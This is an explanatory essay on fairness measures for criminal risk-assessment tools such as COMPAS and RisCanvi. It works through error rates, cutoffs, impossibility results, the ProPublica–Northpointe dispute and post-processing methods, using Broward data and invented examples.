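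A cutoff high enough to reach a likelihood ratio of 32 would probably label almost no one. Suppose the scores of violent reoffenders and of everyone else follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.70. At that cutoff, the label would apply to about one violent reoffender in 50,000. Pollanen estimates that American courts use these tools on more than a million defendants a year, and at a 3 percent base rate only about one person in a million would get the label. Real scores don't follow such curves exactly, especially at the extremes, but an agency still can't expect to solve the problem by raising the cutoff.

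### A model of over-policing

Many tools count marks on a person's record, such as past arrests, missed court dates and pending charges. Heavy policing can add these marks to the records of people who will never commit a violent crime. Suppose a tool labels anyone with three particular marks high-risk, and the marks occur independently of one another. Among people who will not commit a violent crime, each mark appears on 15 percent of records in a lightly policed group and 35 percent in a heavily policed one. The tool then wrongly labels 0.3 percent of these people high-risk in the first group and 4.3 percent in the second. Each mark is 2.3 times as common in the second group, but the false positive rate is almost 13 times as high.

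Pollanen proves a general version of this result, called the "Surveillance Ceiling", and illustrates it with ten moderately correlated marks. Both groups have a 3 percent rate of violence, and 62.4 percent of future violent offenders in each group get the label. The false positive rate is 1.1 percent in the lightly policed group and 14.8 percent in the other. The likelihood ratios are therefore 57 and 4.2, and the PPVs are 64 percent and 11 percent, respectively.

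Those numbers follow from the assumptions Pollanen chose. Pollanen sets the rate of violence equal across groups and assumes that policing adds marks only to the records of people who will not be violent. In practice, policing would presumably add marks to violent people's records too. When Pollanen makes marks about 10 percent more common among violent people in the heavily policed group, the gap in PPV shrinks from about sixfold to fivefold.

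Pollanen checks the model by comparing black and white defendants in Broward. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors on average, and their false positive rate for violence was 2.9 times as high. This fits the model, but it would also happen if the extra risk factors reflected real differences in offending, because raising a group's scores for any reason puts more of its members who would not commit violence above a high cutoff.

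ProPublica's fuller violence sample gives the model only weak support. The likelihood ratio was lower for black defendants (1.6) than for white defendants (2.0), as the model predicts. But the model also assumes that equal shares of violent reoffenders in each group had the high-risk label, and the shares were 62 percent for black reoffenders and 37 percent for white ones. The PPV was higher for black defendants (21 percent against 17) because more of them had a recorded violent reoffence (14 percent against 9). If both groups had a 3 percent base rate, the PPV would be about 5 percent for black defendants and 6 percent for white defendants. Over-policing can plausibly make a label less informative, but nothing in the Broward data suggests an effect close to the one in Pollanen's example.

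### What one label hides

With a cutoff of 5 in Broward, the high-risk label covers everyone who scores from 5 to 10, and their risks are very different. A score of 10 multiplies the odds of general reoffending by about 4. A score of 5 multiplies them by only 1.06, so a defendant with that score is only slightly more likely to reoffend than average.

The label given to a person near the cutoff may also depend on which model the agency uses, because many models have similar overall accuracy but differ on individual cases. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) describes this as predictive multiplicity.

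To study RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, Singh and Castillo built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, then applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019. The models weighted the same facts about a prisoner very differently, but two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91 percent of the time. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70 percent of people, and most of the rest were close to the cutoff.

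Earlier studies, including some of COMPAS, often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their models agreed more because each had to meet extra conditions, such as never lowering a person's score because of an adverse fact. Their figures also cover only the 78 models they found, and adding more could raise but not lower the share of people on whom at least one model disagrees.

One proposal is to give each prisoner the lowest score that any of several equally good models produces, so that a prisoner counts as a likely reoffender only if every model agrees. Castillo (2026) summed up the idea in a post as "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". It follows the legal principle of *favor rei*, which resolves doubt in the defendant's favour. Prisoners usually can't see how a model works, so they can't show that another equally good one would have rated them lower. Under this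 rule they get the lower score without having to show that.

The table shows how it performed on people released in 2019, 29 percent of whom reoffended. The last two rows are calculated from the published error rates.

| | Current RisCanvi | Average single new model | Lowest-risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 5.2% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| FNR | 84.3% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| LR | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| PPV | 55% | 44% | 50% |

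Compared with the average single model, the lowest-risk rule would have wrongly labelled about 200 fewer people and missed about 75 more reoffenders. This is an improvement only if a miss is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrong label. The average of the two error rates fell only from 30.0 to 29.4 percent, so the rule mainly traded wrong labels for misses, much as a higher cutoff would. The current RisCanvi has the highest PPV of the three because it labels so few people high-risk, but it misses 84 percent of reoffenders.

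The rule's accuracy may also come partly from correcting models trained on too few non-reoffenders. To use recent cases, Singh and Castillo included 1,958 people released between 2015 and 2018 who had already reoffended, but nobody from those years who had not, because it takes five years to confirm that someone hasn't reoffended. They name this omission as one reason the rule works well. They haven't yet tested whether prison staff make better decisions with the rule.

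The rule's main weakness is that it depends on how many models an agency builds. Each additional model can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it, so an agency could keep adding models until hardly anyone near the cutoff was labelled high risk. Someone would have to choose the set of models in advance, and that choice is again a judgment about how many missed reoffenders to accept. But the rule is sound in principle for decisions that punish, because a person whose label depends on an arbitrary choice between models has not been shown to be high risk.

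An agency that uses COMPAS can't build such a set from the tool itself, because the weights are secret, but it can count the people closest to the cutoff. In Broward, 681 of the 3,317 defendants labelled high risk, about one in five, scored 5, the lowest score that receives the label.

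## How moving the cutoff changes group disparities

An agency that raises its cutoff labels fewer people high-risk, but the reduction is rarely equal across groups. The gap between two groups' false positive rates can shrink by one measure and grow by another, even if each score corresponds to the same risk of reoffending in both groups.

### Two groups on one scale

Suppose a tool puts people into four bands with reoffence rates of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. These rates hold in both group A and group B, so the tool is calibrated within groups. Each group has 100 members, and the groups differ only in how many fall into each band.

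| Reoffence rate of the band | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 10 |
| 40% | 30 | 20 |
| 60% | 20 | 30 |
| 80% | 10 | 40 |
| People who reoffend | 40 | 60 |

If the high-risk label starts at the 60 percent band, it covers 30 people in group A, 10 of whom do not reoffend. Group A has 60 non-reoffenders, so its false positive rate is 10/60, or 17 percent. In group B, the label covers 70 people, 20 of whom do not reoffend. Group B has 40 non-reoffenders, so its false positive rate is 20/40, or 50 percent.

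| Label starts at | FPR, A / B | Gap | Ratio | FNR, A / B | PPV, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% band | 47% / 80% | 33 points | 1.7 | 20% / 3% | 53% / 64% |
| 60% band | 17% / 50% | 33 points | 3 | 50% / 17% | 67% / 71% |
| 80% band | 3% / 20% | 17 points | 6 | 80% / 47% | 80% / 80% |

Raising the cutoff from the 60 percent band to the 80 percent band halves the gap between the groups' false positive rates in percentage points but doubles the ratio between them, so an agency could truthfully report that the disparity had halved or doubled. The same change leaves the gap in false negative rates at 33 percentage points and cuts the ratio from 3 to 1.7.

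The ratio of false positive rates rises with the cutoff because the ratio of group B members to group A members rises with each step up the scale, from 1 to 4 in the lowest band to 4 to 1 in the highest. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) finds the same pattern in census data, using a screening rule that flags people who match at least a set number of attributes. When the rule required three matches, it wrongly flagged 70 percent of the most exposed group and 17 percent of the least exposed, a ratio of 4. When it required seven, the rates were 7.7 and about 0.1 percent, a ratio of 107, though the gap between them fell from 53 percentage points to 8.

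In the invented case, the two groups' PPVs differ at the two lower cutoffs, even though every band is calibrated. When the label starts at 60 percent, 40 of group B's 70 labelled members are in the 80 percent band, compared with 10 of group A's 30, so the label is right more often in group B. Chouldechova notes more generally that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a particular cutoff.

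When a calibrated score is used with one cutoff, the group with the higher base rate usually, but not always, has the higher FPR. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, states this as a rule. Suppose all 100 members of one group are in the 40 percent band, while another group has 70 members in the 20 percent band and 30 in the 80 percent band. The base rates are 40 and 38 percent. If the label starts at 60 percent, the first group has no false positives and the second has an FPR of 10 percent. The rule holds whenever one group's numbers grow relative to the other's at every step up the scale, as group B's do.

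The Broward data broadly fit that condition. They include 1,522 black and 1,600 white defendants in Northpointe's low band, 1,149 black and 578 white in the medium band, and 1,025 black and 276 white in the high band.

### Broward at different cutoffs

The table gives the two-year figures for black defendants first and white defendants second. ProPublica published the counts for a cutoff of 5 and the false positive rates for a cutoff of 8. The other figures for cutoffs of 8 and above are estimates from the counts at each decile, converted to two years as before.

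| Cutoff | Selection rate | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (everyone) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 51% / 39% |
| 5 | 58.8% / 34.8% | 44.9% / 23.5% | 28.0% / 47.7% | 63% / 59% |
| 8 | 27.7% / 11.2% | 16% / 5% | 61% / 80% | 72% / 71% |
| 9 | 18.0% / 6.6% | 10% / 3.5% | 74% / 89% | 74% / 68% |
| 10 | 7.7% / 2.6% | 3.4% / 1.4% | 88% / 95% | 79% / 68% |

If everyone gets the label, the error rates are equal and the PPVs are the two groups' base rates, which are 12 points apart. At a cutoff of 5, the PPVs are 4 points apart, but the false positive rates differ by 21 points. Chouldechova plotted all the cutoffs and found the same trade-off, with PPVs roughly equal from 5 upwards and error rates unequal across the range.

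Raising the cutoff from 5 to 8 cuts the gap between the groups' false positive rates from 21 points to about 11, but raises the ratio between those rates from 1.9 to about 3. Above 8, the ratio falls back to about 2.5, probably because of the small reversal in white defendants' reoffence rates at deciles 9 and 10.

Much of the PPV gap at a cutoff of 5 arises, as in the invented case, because the black defendants above the cutoff tended to have higher scores than the white defendants above it. Among defendants who scored 5 or more, 47 percent of black defendants and 32 percent of white defendants scored 8 or higher. Within the medium band (5 to 7), about 55 percent of black and 53 percent of white defendants reoffended, and within the high band (8 to 10) the rates were almost equal. The extra reoffenders in the published file inflate all these PPVs but not the false positive rates.

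### The equation that links the measures

Chouldechova showed that the base rate p, the PPV and the two error rates are tied together. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Among people with the label, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV.
2. The number of true positives is the number of reoffenders × (1 − FNR), so the number of false positives is reoffenders × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
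3. Dividing by the number of non-reoffenders gives the FPR, and reoffenders divided by non-reoffenders is p / (1 − p).

Therefore

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The Broward counts at a cutoff of 5 confirm it:

| | p / (1 − p) | (1 − PPV) / PPV | 1 − FNR | Product = FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1,901 / 1,795 = 1.059 | 805 / 1,369 = 0.588 | 1,369 / 1,901 = 0.720 | 44.8% |
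| White defendants | 966 / 1,488 = 0.649 | 349 / 505 = 0.691 | 505 / 966 = 0.523 | 23.5% |
| Ratio | 1.63 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 1.91 |

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the equation implies that their false positive rates must differ. In Broward, the difference in base rates alone would make the FPR 1.63 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. A larger share of black reoffenders are also labelled high-risk, which raises the ratio further, while the slightly higher PPV for black defendants lowers it. At a cutoff of 8, the PPVs are nearly equal, but about 39 percent of black reoffenders and 20 percent of white reoffenders are labelled high-risk, so the ratio rises to 3.

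The equation leaves open which measure must differ between groups. An agency could keep the PPVs equal and match the false positive rates too if it accepted very different false negative rates. Chouldechova calculates that if black defendants had the same PPV and false positive rate as white defendants, their false negative rate would rise from 28 percent to around 70 percent. Letting the PPVs differ allows much smaller changes but requires a different cutoff for each group.

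### The same conflict in the scores themselves

Changing the cutoff can't avoid the conflict, because it already exists in the probabilities themselves. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score calibrated within groups cannot also satisfy two balance conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. "Balance for the positive class" means that reoffenders in both groups have the same average predicted probability, and "balance for the negative class" means the same for non-reoffenders.

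A short argument shows why. In a calibrated group, the probabilities add up to the number of people who reoffend. If x is the average probability among reoffenders and y the average among non-reoffenders, then

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, so p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in two groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is a perfect score, where x is 1, y is 0 and the fraction is undefined.

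In the invented case, reoffenders have an average probability of 50 percent in group A and 67 percent in group B. Non-reoffenders average 33 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B. Both 17-point gaps arise without any cutoff.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, turned this all-or-nothing result into an equation for how large the gaps must be. It applies to any score whose probabilities are right for the population as a whole:

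weighted balance gaps + weighted calibration gaps = mean squared error × (group's share of reoffenders − its share of non-reoffenders)

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a reoffence and 0 for none. Each gap is weighted by the share of people with that outcome or score, multiplied by a × (1 − a), where a is one group's share of those people. A gap therefore has the most weight where there are many people and both groups are well represented.

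In the invented case, the mean squared error is 0.20, and group B has 60 percent of the reoffenders and 40 percent of the non-reoffenders. The right-hand side, which Elzayn and Goldin call the "total unfairness budget", is therefore 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.04. The calibration gaps are zero and each balance gap contributes 0.167 × 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.02, so the left-hand side is also 0.04. The budget would be zero if the mean squared error were zero or the base rates were equal, and Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows from this.

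A version for labels replaces the calibration gaps with the PPV and FOR gaps, and the balance gaps with the FPR and FNR gaps. For Broward's black and white defendants, a cutoff of 5 gives a budget of 0.226 × (0.663 − 0.547), or 0.0263. Calculating the four weighted gaps separately, using the counts, gives the same total. A cutoff of 8 gives a budget of about 0.0269.

| Share of the budget | Cutoff of 5 | Cutoff of 8 (estimated) |
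|---|---|---|
| FPR gap | 32% | 17% |
| FNR gap | 24% | 23% |
| PPV gap | 15% | 1% |
| FOR gap | 30% | 59% |

Raising the cutoff therefore roughly halves the FPR gap's contribution but leaves the total disparity slightly larger, and most of it moves to unlabelled people. At a cutoff of 5, 35 percent of unlabelled black defendants and 29 percent of unlabelled white defendants reoffended. At 8, the rates are about 44 and 35 percent, because the unlabelled group now includes everyone who scored 5 to 7, and about two-thirds of them are black.

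The budget shrinks when predictions become more accurate. Elzayn and Goldin trained four kinds of model on the COMPAS data with varying numbers of inputs, and the total fell as accuracy rose, much as the equation predicts. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that reducing false positives need not increase false negatives. This is true if an agency can find a better predictor, but not if it can only adjust the cutoff on an existing tool.

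The equation adds gaps with their signs, so two disparities in opposite directions can cancel out in the total even though both still exist. It also assumes a yes-or-no outcome. Elzayn and Goldin constructed an example with a continuous outcome in which an imperfect score was both calibrated and balanced although the groups' average outcomes differed. It is unclear whether this could happen with a measure such as the total harm of someone's later offences.

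### The dispute over ProPublica's cutoff

In its critique of *Machine Bias*, Northpointe argued, among other objections, that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by merging the medium and high bands. ProPublica replied that the disparity was "starker" when only scores of 8 or more counted as high risk, since black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk.

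Both statements are correct. Raising the cutoff from 5 to 8 reduces the number of black non-reoffenders labeled high risk from 805 to about 290, so Northpointe was right that the cutoff greatly affects the rate. But the disparity is starker at 8 only when measured as a ratio.

Chouldechova gives another reason to doubt that 8 is the natural choice. Studies from Pennsylvania rated a miss as between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. With Broward's corrected rates, even a ratio of 2.6 would put the cutoff at 3, lower than ProPublica's. However, the Philadelphia estimate concerned supervision, not jail. Whether 5 or 8 is right depends on what the label is for.

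Northpointe also suggested that defendants' deciles might come from different norm groups, which would make the cutoff vary from person to person. ProPublica replied that it had used the low, medium and high labels that Northpointe had assigned. This is a good answer for testing the labels that Broward's officials saw.

### The dispute over base rates

Northpointe's more serious criticism was that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates. ProPublica replied that it had accounted for this with a logistic regression. In that analysis, black defendants were 45 percent more likely to score 5 or more than white defendants of the same age and sex, with similar criminal histories and the same outcome over two years.

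Controlling for the outcome does not solve the problem, as the invented case shows. When the label starts at 60 percent, 10 of group A's non-reoffenders have it and 50 do not, while group B's split 20 and 20, so the odds of getting the label are five times as high in group B. They are also five times as high among reoffenders, who split 50 to 10 in group B and 20 to 20 in group A. A regression that controlled for reoffending would show a large group effect, even though each band has the same reoffence rate in both groups, because two people who did not reoffend did not necessarily have the same risk beforehand.

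Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high, so those factors explain only part of the gap. The rest could come from other COMPAS questions whose answers differ by race, but we can't tell from the regression whether those questions help to predict reoffending.

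In ProPublica's counts, 63 percent of black defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 59 percent of white defendants (the PPV for each group). ProPublica concluded instead that white defendants with a higher score were more likely to reoffend, because the likelihood ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants. That ratio measures only how much the label raises the odds of reoffending, and black defendants started from higher odds.

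ProPublica and Northpointe had little to disagree about on how well the tool ranked defendants by risk within each group. ProPublica's concordance was 62.5 percent for white defendants and 62.3 percent for black defendants. It objected that Northpointe had compared the groups using smoothed curves, which hid differences at individual scores. Even equal ranking accuracy, though, would not have produced equal error rates.

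### Which error rate matters

Northpointe called the FPR and the FNR "model errors" and said that ProPublica had presented them as "target population errors", meaning the share of labelled people who do not reoffend and the share of unlabelled people who do. Among defendants labelled high-risk, 37 percent of black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants did not reoffend. Among those without the label, 35 percent of black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants did. The tool seems harsh towards black defendants when judged by the FPR, but if anything lenient when judged by these percentages.

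Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, adds a third comparison, between the share of a group labelled high-risk and the share who reoffend. Among black defendants, 58.8 percent were labelled high-risk and 51.4 percent reoffended. Among white defendants, 34.8 percent were labelled high-risk and 39.3 percent reoffended. Miconi proves that when base rates differ, an imperfect predictor that equalises one of these three kinds of measure across groups must leave differences in the other two. A critic can therefore always find a measure by which a tool looks biased. Miconi also warns that this does not excuse real discrimination.

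Long argues that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness. In his main example, a caving trip is unsafe for people over six feet tall, but the organisers know only the length of each person's stride. Suppose a given stride implies the same chance of being too tall for men and women. More men than women will have long strides, and fewer men will be short enough to go. A stride cutoff might then wrongly exclude 40 of 80 eligible men but only 20 of 100 eligible women, without overestimating any man's height. To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women while accepting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

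In bail decisions too, equal false positive rates with calibrated scores would mean jailing some white defendants while releasing black defendants with the same risk. Long adds that if a high score led to a cash payment instead of jail, equal false positive rates would require black defendants to score higher than white defendants to receive it.

The FPR also depends on people who are not labelled high-risk. If police arrested 40 more members of group B, all in the 20 percent band, the group would gain 32 non-reoffenders and its FPR would fall from 50 to 28 percent, even though nobody already in the group would be treated any better.

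The reply is that the gap still measures a burden that real people bear. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone with the label a longer penalty than everyone without it. The average difference between non-reoffenders in two groups is then

extra penalty = (longer penalty − shorter penalty) × difference in FPR

If Broward jailed for 30 days everyone who scored 5 or more and released the rest, black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than their white counterparts. With a cutoff of 8, the difference would be about 3 days. This difference depends on the percentage-point gap between the two groups' false positive rates, so by this measure the higher cutoff reduces the disparity even though the ratio of those rates rises. Among reoffenders, the difference would fall only slightly, from 5.9 days to about 5.5.

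Chouldechova found higher false positive rates for black defendants even among those with few prior offences, including those facing only a misdemeanour charge. If the label leads to help rather than punishment, though, the group with more false positives receives more of that help.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the middle position that the right measure depends on the decision. It suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads. In its worked example, two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent have similar positive predictive values, but their false positive rates are 26.7 and 9.3 percent.

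Long has the stronger argument about the tool, because an accurate, calibrated score would usually produce unequal false positive rates. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that Stevenson also declined to treat these unequal rates as a measure of racial bias and wrote that most other researchers do the same. But an agency is responsible for its whole policy, including how many harmless people it jails and who they are. Chouldechova's equation measures that harm whether or not the score is at fault. Long also takes the recorded base rates as given, though he acknowledges that they count rearrests, not crimes.

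With the same controls as before, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to score 5 or more, a larger gap than the one by race. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) checked 58 groups defined by combinations of race, sex and age for false positive rates at least 5 points above the average. To allow for so many comparisons, their method limits the expected share of mistaken findings to 10 percent. An agency that compares several cutoffs as well as several groups needs a similar precaution.

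### A contest that rewarded labelling nobody

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, ran a contest to forecast which people on parole in Georgia would be arrested again. More than 70 teams competed. Some of the prizes rewarded fairness as well as accuracy, using the formula

score = (1 − mean squared error) × (1 − difference in FPR between black and white people)

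The institute chose to focus on false positives because unnecessary supervision can harm the people who receive it and takes officers' time from others. A forecast counted as positive if its probability was at least 0.5. Only 29.8 percent of the parolees were rearrested in the first year, so few forecasts reached 0.5.

Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, found that forecasts could score well if every probability of 0.5 or more was replaced with 0.4999. No one was then labelled high-risk, so both groups' false positive rates were zero and the penalty for a difference between them disappeared. Accuracy fell only slightly because the change affected few people. A parolee whose forecast dropped from 0.70 to 0.4999 was still just as likely to be rearrested.

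In *NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Report for Team PASDA*, Porter and Mohler (2022) give results for an ordinary linear model at three cutoffs. The last column shows the score after they held every probability just below the cutoff.

| Cutoff | FPR, black / white | Gap | Score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 48.5% / 35.4% | 13.1 points | 0.702 | 0.798 |
| 0.5 | 4.8% / 3.0% | 1.8 points | 0.793 | 0.808 |
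| 0.7 | 0% / 0% | 0 | 0.808 | 0.808 |

Every row uses the same model, but the measured disparity ranges from 13 points to zero depending on the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.7, the model appears perfectly fair because it labels almost no one high-risk.

The team used this method for women and placed first, third and second in the fairness category over the three rounds. Another winning team, MCHawks, also biased its forecasts towards low risk, a solution that the abstract of *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model* (2022) calls "trivial". Wheeler (2021), in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge*, objected that a threshold of 0.5 makes no sense in practice. It implies that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and officials who supervise parolees may well disagree.

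The institute observed that the winners had smaller penalties than other entrants and suggested that fairness improves with accuracy. At least some of those penalties were small for a different reason. Mohler and Porter themselves say that forecasts of this kind are useless in practice, because an agency needs to identify the people who require more support.

Porter and Mohler write that they would have chosen another method if the contest had scored false negatives. But a penalty on the gap in false negative rates would have had the same flaw, because a forecast that labels nobody high-risk misses every reoffender in both groups and so leaves no gap. Requiring every team to label the same share of parolees, such as the riskiest 30 percent, would have prevented teams from avoiding the penalty this way.

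## Separate cutoffs for separate groups, and the alternatives

With a cutoff of 5 in Broward, 45 percent of black defendants who did not reoffend received the high-risk label, compared with 24 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend. An agency that wants to narrow this gap can give each group its own cutoff or change some labels at random. It can also keep one cutoff for everyone and change which cases the label covers or what happens to people who receive it.

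### Why one cutoff prevents the most crime

In the two invented groups from the previous section, people fall into bands with reoffence rates of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. Group A has 40, 30, 20 and 10 members in those bands, and group B has 10, 20, 30 and 40. If a court detains everyone in the 60 and 80 percent bands, it holds 30 people from A and 70 from B. Of these 100 people, 70 would have reoffended.

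Suppose the court must instead detain 50 people from each group. It has to release 20 members of B with a 60 percent risk and detain 20 members of A with a 40 percent risk. The total number of people detained stays the same, but 4 more people reoffend, because 20 × 0.6 − 20 × 0.4 = 4.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove in general that detention does the most net good when the court detains everyone above the same break-even risk, whatever their race, and nobody else. If the court must also equalise detention rates or false positive rates between groups, the best rule still detains the riskiest people in each group first, but the cutoffs will almost always differ.

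"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimates the effect of fairness requirements in Broward County. It uses its own model of violent reoffending, trained on data about black and white defendants, which had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the COMPAS violence score. The paper assumes that the court would detain 30 percent of defendants, the share COMPAS rated medium or high risk. A single cutoff would detain 40 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32 percent of black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants. The table compares this rule with three that meet a fairness requirement and detain the same number of people.

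| Requirement | Detainees a single cutoff would release | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

With equal false positive rates, released defendants would commit 107 violent crimes for every 100 under the single cutoff.

These percentages depend on several assumptions. The calculation treats all violent crimes as equally harmful, and all detentions as equally harmful, although jailing a child's only carer does more harm than jailing someone with no dependants. It counts arrests within two years, while many detentions last only weeks. The sample of 3,377 people includes everyone arrested for violence within two years, but includes others only if they had two full years of freedom. The same kind of rule let extra reoffenders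 into ProPublica's file. If the extra people had typical scores, this inflates the number of crimes but has little effect on the percentage increases.

A single cutoff doesn't guarantee fair treatment either, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues show with an invented example. Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20 percent, and a court detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 30 percent. The agency that scores them uses criminal records to sort black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20 percent. The scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only black defendants. To detect this, an auditor has to examine how the agency produced the scores.

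### Changing labels at random

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes a way to equalise both error rates across groups without rebuilding the tool. The agency starts with the existing labels and, for each of two groups, sets the probability that a labelled person keeps the label and the probability that an unlabelled person receives it. A standard optimisation method finds the probabilities that equalise the error rates with the fewest mistakes. Once these are set, the agency needs only each person's group and label, so the method works even when the tool's formula is secret, as with COMPAS.

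Suppose the invented groups start with a cutoff at the 60 percent band. If a lottery then gives the high-risk label to a quarter of the unlabelled members of A and removes it from a quarter of the labelled members of B, the FPR and FNR both become 37.5 percent in each group. The expected number of errors among the 200 people rises from 60 to 75.

Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, adapted the method to count errors by whether defendants would reoffend if released. For defendants who stayed in jail, they estimated this from released defendants with similar ages, records and charges. They applied the method to 5,278 black and white defendants in Broward, with a cutoff of 5, and allowed the groups' error rates to differ by up to 5 percentage points. The resulting rule moves 9 percent of black defendants labelled high risk to low risk, and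 23 percent of white defendants labelled low risk to high risk.

| | Original label | After random changes |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, black defendants | 43% | 39% |
| FPR, white defendants | 24% | 42% |
| FNR, black defendants | 30% | 36% |
| FNR, white defendants | 53% | 41% |
| All errors | 36% | 39% |

The rule nearly closes the gap in false positive rates, but mostly by making white defendants worse off. Their rate rises by 18 percentage points, while the rate for black defendants falls by 4. Applying the same probabilities to the published Broward file would move about 195 black defendants down and 370 white defendants up. The lottery also doesn't take the decile into account, so a white defendant who scored 1 is as likely to move up as one who scored 4, although about 16 percent of people who score 1 reoffend, compared with about 35 percent of those who score 4.

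Mishler and colleagues present the Broward result as an illustration, because the data may leave out facts that affected both release and reoffending. They also show that the method can fail when one type of error counts for more than the other. On data from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, it labelled every call high risk once a miss counted more than twice as much as a false positive, and almost none once a false positive counted more than 1.5 times as much as a miss. Both results make the error rates equal but don't help staff decide which calls to investigate.

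### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

Chouldechova and Kleinberg's group showed that the same scores, or the same labels, generally can't be both calibrated and balanced when base rates differ. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) avoids the conflict by requiring calibration only of the scores and equal error rates only of the labels. It proves that a label can come from calibrated scores and one common cutoff if, in every group, the reoffence rate is at least as high as the cutoff among people labelled high-risk (the PPV) and below the cutoff among everyone else (the FOR).

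For example, suppose the cutoff for the invented groups is a 50 percent risk. Group A keeps its scores, so its 60 and 80 percent bands get the label. In group B, the agency merges the 20, 40 and 60 percent bands. Of the 60 people in those bands, 28 reoffend, so the agency gives everyone in the merged band a score of 47 percent. That score is calibrated but falls below the cutoff, so only B's 80 percent band gets the label. The false positive rates are now 17 percent in A and 20 percent in B, and the false negative rates are 50 percent in A and 47 percent in B.

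Reich and Vijaykumar's algorithm equalises error rates between groups by changing the scores as little as possible, with some randomisation. They applied it to COMPAS with a cutoff of 54 percent, which implies that a false positive is 1.17 times as bad as a miss. The algorithm removed the difference in error rates between black and white defendants and kept the new scores calibrated.

However, the new scores contain less information. In the invented case, a judge sees 47 percent both for a member of B whose risk is 60 percent and for another whose risk is 20 percent. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' dishonest agency used the same technique when it gave every white defendant the group average. Reich and Vijaykumar use it openly and for a different purpose, but an agency that adopted their method would still withhold what it knows about individuals. The error rates are also equal only at the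 chosen cutoff, or within a narrow range around it if the agency plans for one, and the PPVs still differ between groups.

### Equal PPV and equal FOR

*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* proposes assigning the high-risk label so that the reoffence rate among labelled people is the same in both racial groups, as is the rate among unlabelled people. Calibrated scores alone don't ensure this, because one group may have more people at the top of the scale, which raises the reoffence rate among its labelled members (its PPV).

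Benger and Ligett's solution starts from an equation that holds in each group:

base rate = selection rate × PPV + (1 − selection rate) × FOR

At any selection rate, labelling the people with the highest scores gives a group its highest possible PPV. The agency can lower the PPV by assigning some labels at random, which moves both the PPV and the FOR towards the base rate. The algorithm finds the combinations of PPV and FOR that both groups can reach and picks the most accurate. That combination is usually at the limit of what one group can reach but within the other's limit, so one group often has a plain cutoff and the other a partly random rule.

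In the invented case, group B can keep its cutoff at the 60 percent band, while group A's label covers everyone in its 80 percent band and three in eight people from its 60 percent band, chosen by lottery. Both groups then have a PPV of 71 percent and a FOR of 33 percent. The table compares this rule with the others, with group A's figures first.

| Rule | FPR | FNR | PPV | FOR | Expected errors |
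|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff at 60% | 17% / 50% | 50% / 17% | 67% / 71% | 29% / 33% | 60 |
| Cutoff at 60% for A, 80% for B | 17% / 20% | 50% / 47% | 67% / 80% | 29% / 47% | 66 |
| Random changes to a quarter of labels | 37.5% / 37.5% | 37.5% / 37.5% | 53% / 71% | 29% / 47% | 75 |
| Equal PPV and FOR | 8% / 50% | 69% / 17% | 71% / 71% | 33% / 33% | 62.5 |

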